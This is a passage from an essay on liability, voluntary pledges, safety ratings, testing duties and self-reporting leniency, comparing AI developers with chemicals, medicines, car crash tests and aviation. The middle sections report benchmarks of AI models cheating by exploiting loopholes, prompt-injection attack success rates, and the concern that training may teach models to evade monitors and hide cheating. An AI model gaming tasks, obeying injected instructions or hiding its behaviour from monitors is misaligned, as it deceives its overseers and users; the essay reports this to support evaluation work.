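Zipursky and Goldberg replied that Polinsky and Shavell overlook other benefits of liability and that their evidence comes nowhere near proving the claim. The evidence is limited, because accident rates depend on many things besides lawsuits and a modest improvement could be hard to see. Experienced regulators also oversee aircraft, cars and vaccines, and Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies on regulators as well as customers. Frontier AI developers have faced serious regulation only since 2025 or 2026, and still face none in most of the world.

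Polinsky and Shavell also accept that customers respond weakly to harm that is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Many overlooked risks are like this, including dependence on a chatbot.

Reputation gives companies the least incentive to prevent harm when the victims aren't customers, because they have no business to take elsewhere. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for liability is stronger when a company harms people who aren't its customers. Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be the developer's customers, so an argument against product liability gives little reason to oppose penalties for catastrophes.

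Reputation can also discourage a company from investigating, because customers react to what they believe about a product. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later found that driver error was the cause. In the worked example, suppose news of a hazard would cost the developer $30 million in sales even if it fixed the problem before anyone got hurt. Testing would then cost $7 million on average, more than the $6 million it expects to lose by not testing. The developer will test only if it expects news of a hazard to cost it less than $20 million.

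### Promises that developers can withdraw

Developers try to reassure customers and governments by publishing safety frameworks like those that California and New York now require. At least twelve developers have published one since the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Publishing them was voluntary at first, and developers still decide much of what goes into them.

OpenAI's framework shows how a developer can drop a risk from the list it tracks. The first version, from December 2023, covered four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, as medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address that risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating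 misuse.

A reasonable argument for this change is that the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and how, which a test before release can't easily measure. But a restriction on political campaigning doesn't measure how persuasive the next model is. OpenAI has since signed the European code, which requires it to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its own framework.

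According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. This is a problem for the market argument, because reputational pressure should be strongest when a company publicly breaks a promise.

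### The White House accord

The largest voluntary arrangement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
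- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The list includes no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

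The accord has some advantages over a law. The companies set deadlines within about two months of signing it, and it covers some companies that have done badly in safety ratings. Under the accord, directors also receive bad news, including problems their engineers have found that they may not otherwise hear about. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the measures are meant to give customers and the public more confidence in AI, so a company that ignored the measures would risk losing some of that confidence.

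The only penalty for ignoring the US AI accord's commitments is embarrassment. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the public may not be able to tell which companies have hired lenient auditors.

The auditor also has the narrow task of checking whether a company's existing controls work as intended. This may reveal that the company manages a known danger badly, but an auditor could do it well without ever asking whether the company had missed a danger. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice, and those meetings might be a better place to raise neglected risks.

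### Grading developers

Customers can't reward a safe developer unless they can tell which developers are safe. Public ratings are meant to solve this by reducing a large amount of technical evidence to a grade or a percentage.

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public documents and a voluntary company survey, with a cut-off date of 3 June. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones private.

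The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). An A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
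| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

The companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns disasters that could threaten humanity. The best grade there was a D+, compared with a B- for current harms. The gap would make sense if companies worked hardest on dangers that their customers notice, but the experts may simply have graded existential safety more strictly.

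Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched in December 2026, covers 17 sets of tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One set measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole instead of doing its task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

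Another set of tests measures how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Google therefore had one of the best models on one test and one of the worst on another. A business choosing a model for its email system could use these numbers directly, whereas a C+ for the whole company would be of little use.

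Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model ranked best on cheating in the tracker, so a second source is useful. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its own cheating test, CheatBench, a few weeks earlier. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, and Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%. Gemini scored 75% and Grok 78%. Both sources put Claude near the top and Grok near the bottom, but the rates differ greatly and OpenAI leads only in the tracker. The two groups may have tested different versions of some models. Even so, a developer with a bad result on one test may be able to advertise a good result on another.

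### Whether ratings have changed what developers do

There is little evidence so far that a rating has made an AI developer safer. Gray Swan's tracker is only days old. Of the eight companies in both editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven scored lower the second time, although most of the leaders' scores fell only slightly and the institute had added two indicators for current harms.

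Meta is the company most likely to have responded to the ratings. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. But the institute notes that several developers, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so Meta may have been preparing for regulators rather than for the experts who grade it.

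Anthropic's result suggests that customers who look only at a grade may not learn that a company has broken a promise. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, and the institute told it to reverse the decision. Yet its overall score fell by only 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. The experts may have thought the new framework made up for the weaker pledge, since it is fairly detailed and commits the company to outside audits.

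The institute also gives each company a list of ways to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Many of the suggestions are worthwhile, such as publishing a policy for whistleblowers. But a company that follows such a list may put its effort into whatever the experts grade.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores or encourage curiosity. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher loses some pay for each hour spent on curiosity, and so shifts time toward raising scores. Larger payments shift more time. If curiosity matters enough, the school may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on the teacher's own interest in doing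 both jobs well.

The result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's time and on the worker being willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. When work on one task makes the other easier, a reward for the first can improve both.

Suppose a developer's safety team has 12 weeks before a release. It can run tests that count towards a public rating or search for dangers the rating doesn't cover. On either task, each of the first six weeks prevents $3 million of expected harm and each later week prevents $1 million. A team that spends six weeks on each task prevents $36 million of expected harm. If the rating leads it to spend all 12 weeks on the rated tests, it prevents only $24 million.

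A careless developer might spend only two weeks on each task without the rating, preventing $12 million of harm. If the rating leads it to stop searching and spend 12 weeks on the rated tests, it too prevents $24 million, twice as much as before. The rating is therefore most useful for companies at the bottom of the table, which do little unmeasured work that they could drop, and riskiest for those that already search widely.

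### What happened to the passenger side

American crash tests offer a way to check this theory against a mature rating system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, rates new cars and gives awards to the safest. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. These crashes are dangerous because the barrier misses the main structure that absorbs the impact. IIHS always ran the test on the driver's side, since the passenger seat is sometimes empty.

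Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS next crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. If it had rated the results, one would have been good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The 2015 Toyota RAV4 did worst. The crash pushed its structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door came open. On the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Both cars looked different on the two sides once engineers had removed the bumper covers. Two others looked the same on both sides but still protected passengers less than drivers. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and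 Nolan, 2016) gives the technical results.

IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in an older test, in which the barrier hits 40% of the car's width, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car from the US, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and only on one side.

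The case supports part of Holmström and Milgrom's theory, because manufacturers improved what IIHS measured and often left the rest unchanged. But IIHS didn't test how well older models protected passengers, so there is no evidence that the driver's-side test made passengers less safe. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars sooner. The sample was small, and steering columns and pedals can strengthen the driver's side regardless of the designer's intent.

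IIHS extended its ratings to the passenger's side in 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure. For 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger rating to win the institute's top award. By April of that year, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, as FenderBender (2018) reported, compared with one of seven in 2016. The two groups may not have contained the same models, but the quick improvement suggests that manufacturers had been able to protect passengers all along.

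### Making ratings harder to game

Raters can replace a test once most products pass it. When IIHS introduced its first side-impact test in 2003, only about one model in five earned a good rating. By the time it introduced a tougher version, all 20 small SUVs it tested had a good rating on the old test. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* shows that their results on the new test varied widely. The old test had saved lives, so a rating can do a lot of good before it needs replacing.

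Raters can also get manufacturers to fix more weaknesses by not revealing in advance which ones they will test. Suppose it costs $20 million to strengthen one side of a car, and a good rating is worth $50 million in sales. If the test always hits the driver's side, the manufacturer strengthens only that side. If IIHS chooses a side at random after the design is final, strengthening the second side raises the chance of a good rating from 50% to 100%, which is worth $25 million, so the manufacturer strengthens both.

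A secret test works less well when there are many possible dangers, because it spreads the same reward over all of them. With ten dangers and one random test, removing each danger adds only $5 million to the expected value of the rating, so a manufacturer would remove none if each cost $20 million to remove. It would remove all ten only if a good rating were worth more than $200 million.

AI raters have particular reasons to keep their tests secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them. Mantas Mazeika, who helped to create CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can also accidentally teach models to evade monitors. Training a model against a known cheating test might therefore make it better at hiding its cheating. But raters usually reach a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer can record the questions, so raters would need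 new questions for each round. They could publish the old ones afterwards so that outsiders could check for mistakes.

Even a secret test covers only dangers that the rater has thought of. IIHS discovered the passenger-side problem through an experiment that didn't count towards any rating, and AI raters could set aside part of their budgets for similar work. They could also grade how widely a developer searches for risks. The Future of Life Institute's experts already do this to some extent. OpenAI tied for their highest grade in risk assessment partly because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

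Raters could also give a developer credit for publishing a hazard that nobody had asked about. In the worked example, a developer that expected to lose $30 million in sales by revealing a hazard preferred not to test for it. If the credit won back more than $10 million of those sales, testing would again be the cheaper choice.

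## Whether penalties make firms test: chemicals and medicines

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies look for dangers, while critics such as Ramakrishnan expect it to make them avoid looking. There is too little experience with AI to tell who is right, but lawyers have debated the same question about chemicals and medicines for decades, and those industries have a much longer record of what companies did.

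The best-known version of the critics' case is *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, in which the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that American manufacturers faced almost no penalty for not knowing whether a product was toxic, but risked "crushing liability" if they found out. This is because someone who develops cancer decades after using a product must produce research showing that the product can cause cancer. Victims can't afford such research and the government pays for little of it, so if the manufacturer hasn't done it, there is usually no case. Science can't determine some of what is missing, such as exactly how a result in mice applies to people. But a standard laboratory test would supply much of the rest, and courts made victims responsible for that too.

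In Shavell's model, strict liability leads a firm to test. Wagner objects that the model assumes victims can find out what harmed them. If only the manufacturer would ever do the research, a manufacturer that stays ignorant pays no damages, even under strict liability. They therefore disagree largely about how likely outsiders are to discover the harm on their own.

### The missing tests

Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It found no toxicity data for 25% of the ingredients in medicines and 38% of those in pesticides. For chemicals that generally needed no approval before sale, the figure was 76–82%. The chemicals that looked most worrying had received no more testing than the others.

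Makers of all these products could be sued, but only some had to test them before selling. This suggests that a duty to test leads to more testing than the threat of a lawsuit does. It doesn't show that lawsuits discourage testing, because companies may have skipped the tests to save money. A cancer study of one chemical cost $2–4 million in the mid-1990s.

Wagner also studied 43 chemicals about which little was known. These chemicals typically had 10 to 1,000 times as many patent mentions as toxicity studies, so companies were investing in new uses for them. But the chemicals with the most patents had not received more long-term animal studies (the correlation was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The number of studies of exposed people did closely match the number of court decisions (a correlation of 0.94), which Wagner takes as a sign that research encourages lawsuits.

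Lawsuits can also attract research, and widely used chemicals tend to have more of both. After a 1979 study suggested a link between Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and birth defects, lawsuits multiplied, and the publicity then drew in more scientists. They came to agree that the drug was at most a weak cause of birth defects, but by then the manufacturer had withdrawn it. A company can therefore have reason to fear research even into a fairly safe product. But Wagner accepts that nobody can prove that liability rules caused the lack of testing.

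### What manufacturers did about warning signs

The histories of individual products show more directly how companies made these decisions. A.H. Robins sold a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, which seriously injured thousands of women. According to an internal memo, the company had too little animal data on long-term safety. When the device had been on sale for almost three years, its project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how the uterus affected it. Employees worried that its string could carry bacteria into the uterus. A company scientist examined 303 used strings and found defects in all but 35. The scientist's boss later said under oath that the company had kept no written record of the results.

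Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. The company checked whether leftover tampons from the same boxes met its specifications, but did not study whether tampons could cause infections. In 1980, after an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome, government scientists asked manufacturers for their safety research and received almost none. The scientists then identified the bacterium responsible within three or four weeks.

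Such cases are famous because the companies were caught, so we can't tell from them how common the behaviour was. Supporters of liability can also reply that ignorance was expensive for Robins, and that a better-informed company might have responded to the same threat by testing. According to the victims' lawyers, recalling the Dalkon Shield in 1974 would have cost Robins about $50 million. The company instead spent nearly $500 million on settlements and legal bills, and went bankrupt.

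Both companies already had warning signs, so the cases are better evidence about suspected dangers than about ones nobody had considered. AI developers also receive complaints. A developer would repeat Johnson & Johnson's mistake if it responded to reports of dependence on its chatbot by checking whether each reply had followed its rules.

### Testing before and after sale

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, shows that liability can have opposite effects on the same company at different times. The article is about nanotechnology, which uses engineered particles so small that they may pass through the body's protective barriers. If a company finds a danger before it sells a product, it can cancel the product and owe no damages, so its only reason not to test is the cost of the research. Once the product is on sale, finding a danger also exposes the company to claims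 from everyone it has already harmed.

In Dana's example, a skin cream is already on the market, and a test that costs almost nothing would certainly reveal that it is harmful. If the company runs the test and withdraws the cream, it will owe existing customers $3 million. If it doesn't, its potential liability will grow to $400 million by the time the cream goes out of fashion. But there is only a 0.7% chance that outsiders will ever trace the injuries to the cream, so the company expects to pay $2.8 million. It therefore expects to save $200,000 by not running a test that could prevent most of the harm.

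More generally, let *t* be the cost of the test and *p* the chance that it finds a danger. Let *E* be what the company would owe if it found the danger now, *F* what it would owe if outsiders found it at the end, and *g* the chance that they do. Testing after sale saves the company money only if

*t < p × (g × F − E)*

If *E* is larger than *g × F*, the company won't run the test even if the test is free. Before sale, *E* is zero, and the same company would pay up to $2.8 million for the test.

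Under the same formula, independent research can also give a company a reason to test. If government-funded scientists raised the chance of tracing the injuries from 0.7% to 2%, the company would expect to pay $8 million by waiting, so it would rather test and pay $3 million. This works even if outsiders never find the danger themselves, as long as they are likely enough to find it that the company prefers to find it first.

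Dana would instead reduce *E*. A company that tested its products before sale and kept monitoring them afterwards could no longer be sued for failing to test or monitor, but it could still be sued for ignoring a known danger. The government would oversee the tests and give the public reasonable access to the results. Every company would have to carry liability insurance, with a subsidy for those that took part, so that people who were hurt could be compensated. This protection from lawsuits is much narrower than the immunity in the first version of California's SB 813.

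Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI than ordinary chemicals are, because it had no agreed tests. In 2006 a group of leading scientists expected methods for evaluating the toxicity of engineered nanomaterials to take 5 to 15 years to develop. AI developers have one advantage over the maker of a skin cream, which is that they release new models often and can look for dangers before each release without adding to what they owe for that model. But slow harms such as dependence show up only after release, when *E* has already begun to grow.

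### Making ignorance expensive

In 1997, Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers that had not done even minimal testing, probably one or two short laboratory studies. If a victim had been exposed to such a manufacturer's product and the link to the illness was plausible, the court would presume that the product had caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved the product harmless. A manufacturer that had run a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe would be immune from lawsuits. Companies would get five to ten years' notice, and ideally a panel of scientists would decide which tests counted.

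This approach is weakest when a company's first test gives a worrying result. The company has done the minimum testing, so the victim must prove the case in the usual way, and a thorough follow-up could supply the proof. Wagner accepts that market pressure, not liability, would lead such a company to investigate further. For AI, the panel would also have to name the tests. It could probably do that for a model's ability to help with biological weapons, but not for a danger nobody knows how to measure.

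*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2023) argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. The proposal builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's article *The Knowledge Remedy*, which is about courts making wrongdoers pay for independent research.

Lahav's main example is C8, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon and released into the Ohio River. The company learned in the 1980s that C8 might cause cancer, and it moved women who might become pregnant away from jobs that exposed them to it. Its managers discussed further studies but decided against them because C8 was so useful and profitable. Residents whose drinking water contained C8 couldn't produce the missing evidence themselves. The evidence on birth defects came from only seven workers, two of whose children were affected, and DuPont controlled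 the only laboratory that could measure C8 in blood.

The residents sued, and the settlement required DuPont to spend $107 million on a study of the community. Researchers collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 people. Both sides agreed in advance that if the scientists found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont would stop disputing that C8 could cause it, and if they found none, the residents would give up future claims. The scientists found links to some of the diseases they studied, and about 3,500 people sued.

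A similar order could be useful against an AI developer, which controls the records of how people use its chatbot, much as DuPont controlled the blood test. A court could make the developer pay independent researchers to study those records, with privacy safeguards. However, the remedy requires proof of misconduct, and in the C8 case the investigation began because a farmer's cows were dying. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance in itself, so that courts could act earlier, without proof of injury. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is similar, but it concerns testing that the state considers unsafe rather than a failure to test.

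### A regulator that needed evidence to ask for evidence

Governments can also order tests directly. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) do this only after finding that the existing data on a chemical were insufficient and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach many people or much of the environment. This condition was difficult to meet, and by 1989 the EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals.

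In 1998 the EPA reviewed the publicly available data on roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. Lin reports that it found no toxicity data for nearly half of them and a full set of basic test data for only 7%. An industry association's analysis put the share with full screening data at 47%, which is higher but still less than half.

The Act also gave companies a reason not to volunteer. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argues that environmental laws in general failed to make companies assess the harm they might cause, and penalised those that did by regulating them more. A company that reported a worrying result could expect demands for further tests or restrictions on its product, while one with nothing to report would probably face neither.

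Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the EPA can order tests when it needs the results to assess a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before the chemical goes on sale. But companies still don't have to submit a standard set of test results for a new chemical, so the EPA has to decide what to ask for.

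The Act's first forty years support Casper and colleagues' warning against waiting for evidence of an AI danger before regulating it. If officials need that evidence even to demand a test, a company can keep them from acting by not producing any. The EU's AI Office is better placed, since it can investigate a model without first showing that the model has hurt anyone.

### Studies that companies had kept to themselves

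The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to tell the EPA promptly about any information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but many didn't. In 1991 the EPA offered fixed penalties to companies that searched their files and handed in overdue studies: $15,000 for each study involving effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. The EPA received more than 10,000 studies and reports.

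Companies had evidently done a good deal of research and kept it to themselves, so they knew some things the public did not. This complicates the claim that they chose ignorance. In 1997 Wagner had thought widespread secret research was unlikely, because companies had seen what happened to others when such research came out. The secret research is slightly encouraging about whether firms look for dangers, but discouraging about whether they tell anyone.

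The number probably overstates how much serious evidence companies had hidden. A company that handed in 167 animal studies had reached the $1 million limit and could add more for free. It therefore had good reason to include doubtful studies, in case the EPA later decided that it should have reported them.

AI developers may also know more than they publish, and a similar offer could reveal how much. It would work only if they already had a duty to report bad test results, because a company has no reason to accept a small penalty unless it risks a larger one. The offer would also reveal only the results of tests that someone had already run.

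### No data, no market

Under the European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and submit safety data, or it cannot legally sell the chemical. Larger quantities require more tests. These rules apply even if officials don't suspect a danger and nobody has been hurt. By the 2018 deadline, the last for chemicals already on the market, companies had submitted about 88,000 registrations covering some 21,500 substances.

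REACH also deals with the problem of companies waiting for one another to pay for research. Companies that register the same substance must share the results of animal tests and divide the cost. In the earlier example, none of the five AI developers would pay $10 million on its own for a test that would save each of them $4 million. If the law required them to run the test and split the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead.

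The quality of the data has been much less impressive. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important information missing from about seven in ten of the registrations it examined closely. It had picked many of them because they looked weak, so the rate for all registrations was probably lower. Companies often avoided new tests by arguing that results for a similar chemical were enough. They could generally keep selling a chemical while the agency asked for better data. The law at first required the agency to check only 5% of registrations, which the EU raised to 20% in 2020.

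The threat of losing the market made companies submit data, but it did less to ensure the data were good, because a poor registration seldom led to a ban. A rule that let developers release a model once they had filed a risk assessment would probably have the same result unless officials read the assessments and could stop the release.

REACH also depends on standard tests. International guidelines describe how to test whether a chemical harms fertility, including how many animals to use, and an official can easily see when that test is missing. Running it on thousands of chemicals can reveal that one nobody suspected is dangerous. AI developers could similarly run a fixed set of tests on every model. This would catch unexpected cases of known problems, such as an unusually manipulative model, but not a kind of harm that nobody has written a test for.

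### A reward and a duty for children's medicines

Medicines for children are a rare case in which a government both rewarded companies for investigating a neglected risk and required them to do it. For much of the twentieth century, companies tested most drugs only on adults. Doctors gave them to children anyway, often guessing the dose from the child's weight. Children were a small market and hard to recruit for trials, and a trial might reveal a problem with a drug that was already selling well.

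In 1997 the US Congress offered companies six more months of protection from cheaper copies if they carried out the studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested. The protection covers all sales of the drug, including sales to adults. A 2003 law also lets the FDA require studies in children for many new drugs and new uses of old ones.

Companies that do the studies properly get the extra six months even if the drug turns out to be ineffective or unsafe in children, and even if they have to add a warning. That solves a problem in the worked example, where a developer expected to lose money on a bad result.

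Between 1998 and 2004, companies submitted about 250 studies to earn the reward. The reward and the duty have since led to more than 1,000 changes to drug labels. Some of the findings were important. Studies of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, for example, showed that children under five needed higher doses for their weight and that some children became hostile or aggressive while taking it.

The reward was often far larger than it needed to be. In a 2007 article in *JAMA*, Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated the costs and returns for nine drugs. The studies of a typical drug cost the company $12.3 million, and the extra six months without cheaper competitors brought in $134.3 million after costs. Net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Patients and insurers paid for those gains because cheaper versions arrived later.

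The size of the reward depends on a drug's sales, mostly to adults, and not on how much children need the research. A company has a strong reason to study a best-selling blood-pressure pill but little reason to study an old antibiotic that already has cheap competitors. The duty can cover less profitable new drugs, but companies have been slow to comply. Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in 2019 that companies had completed only about a third of the 222 studies in children that the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2007 and 2014. One likely reason is that, for years, a company that missed a deadline under the duty usually faced little more than a public letter. To earn the reward, by contrast, a company must finish its studies before its protection runs out.

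This is the strongest evidence in either industry that a reward can make companies study something they had neglected for decades. A regulator could use the same approach for some AI risks, for example by paying a developer for a sound study of how a year of using its chatbot affects teenagers, whatever the result. The reward would have to take another form, such as a tax credit, because AI developers don't depend on patents that are about to expire. The FDA also knew exactly what to ask for, namely the right dose for a child and the side effects. An AI regulator could write an equally precise request about teenagers and chatbots, but not about a danger it had never thought of.

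## Whether leniency makes firms report: aviation and pollution control

A government can also be lenient with companies that report their own failures. In 1991 the EPA offered small fixed penalties to chemical companies that handed over studies they had withheld, and it received thousands. Some people want similar protection for AI developers. A developer is usually the first to know when its model has misbehaved, and an honest report lets others guard against the same problem. Others fear that leniency would let a developer confess to a failure, pay a small penalty and carry on as before.

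### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient a regulator should be. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million, and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding a violation that a company conceals. Concealment then costs the company $3 million on average, so it will report if the penalty for a reported violation is slightly less than $3 million. More generally, let *s* be the fine for a concealed violation, *p* the chance of detection and *r* the penalty for a reported one. The company reports if

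*r < p × s*

and the regulator should set *r* just below that limit.

This partly answers the fear that leniency excuses violations. A company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay about $3 million whether or not it would report itself, so the discount hardly weakens the deterrent. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. But a larger discount would weaken the deterrent. If the penalty for a reported violation were $1 million, a company could break the rule, report itself and pay a third of what it would otherwise expect to pay.

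Leniency stops working when detection is very unlikely. With a 1% chance of detection, concealment costs only $100,000 on average. If reporting would cost the company $500,000 in legal fees and bad publicity, it will stay silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. A $300 million fine for concealment would bring the expected cost back to $3 million, but few laws allow such a fine and many companies couldn't pay it.

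Kaplow and Shavell also point out that a company may not know it has broken a rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has, and an audit costing $200,000 would show for certain. If the company doesn't audit, it expects to pay 10% of $3 million, or $300,000. If it audits and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $200,000 plus 10% of *r*, so the audit is worthwhile only if *r* is below $1 million. A penalty just under $3 million would therefore give companies a reason to report violations they already know about, but not to look for others. If the audit cost more than $300,000, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if reported violations carried no penalty.

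### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976 (NASA, 2026).

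Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for more details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the system's director said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports.

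The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes. If it discovers a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for someone who has reported it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incidents that show a lack of competence. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

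For honest mistakes, *r* is therefore zero. This weakens deterrence only slightly, because people don't plan inadvertent violations, and deliberate ones still carry the full penalty.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Many of the resulting changes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that marked closed pavement, so that pilots wouldn't think the area was in use. The reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which forbids crews from doing anything inessential during critical parts of a flight. People can report any hazard, whether or not it breaks a rule, so the system can pick up dangers that no regulator has asked about. Most AI bounty programmes, by contrast, pay only for the kinds of flaws the developer has specified.

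### Airlines that report themselves

Airline employees can also report through Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union review each report and agree on a correction. A separate FAA programme covers violations by the airline itself. An airline can avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent, the airline reports it before the FAA learns of it, and the airline stops it immediately and fixes the cause.

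Southwest Airlines' case shows how leniency for self-reporting can go wrong. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. Leniency was conditional on ending the violation, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for about another week, and the FAA supervisor responsible for enforcing the condition let it. Several of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

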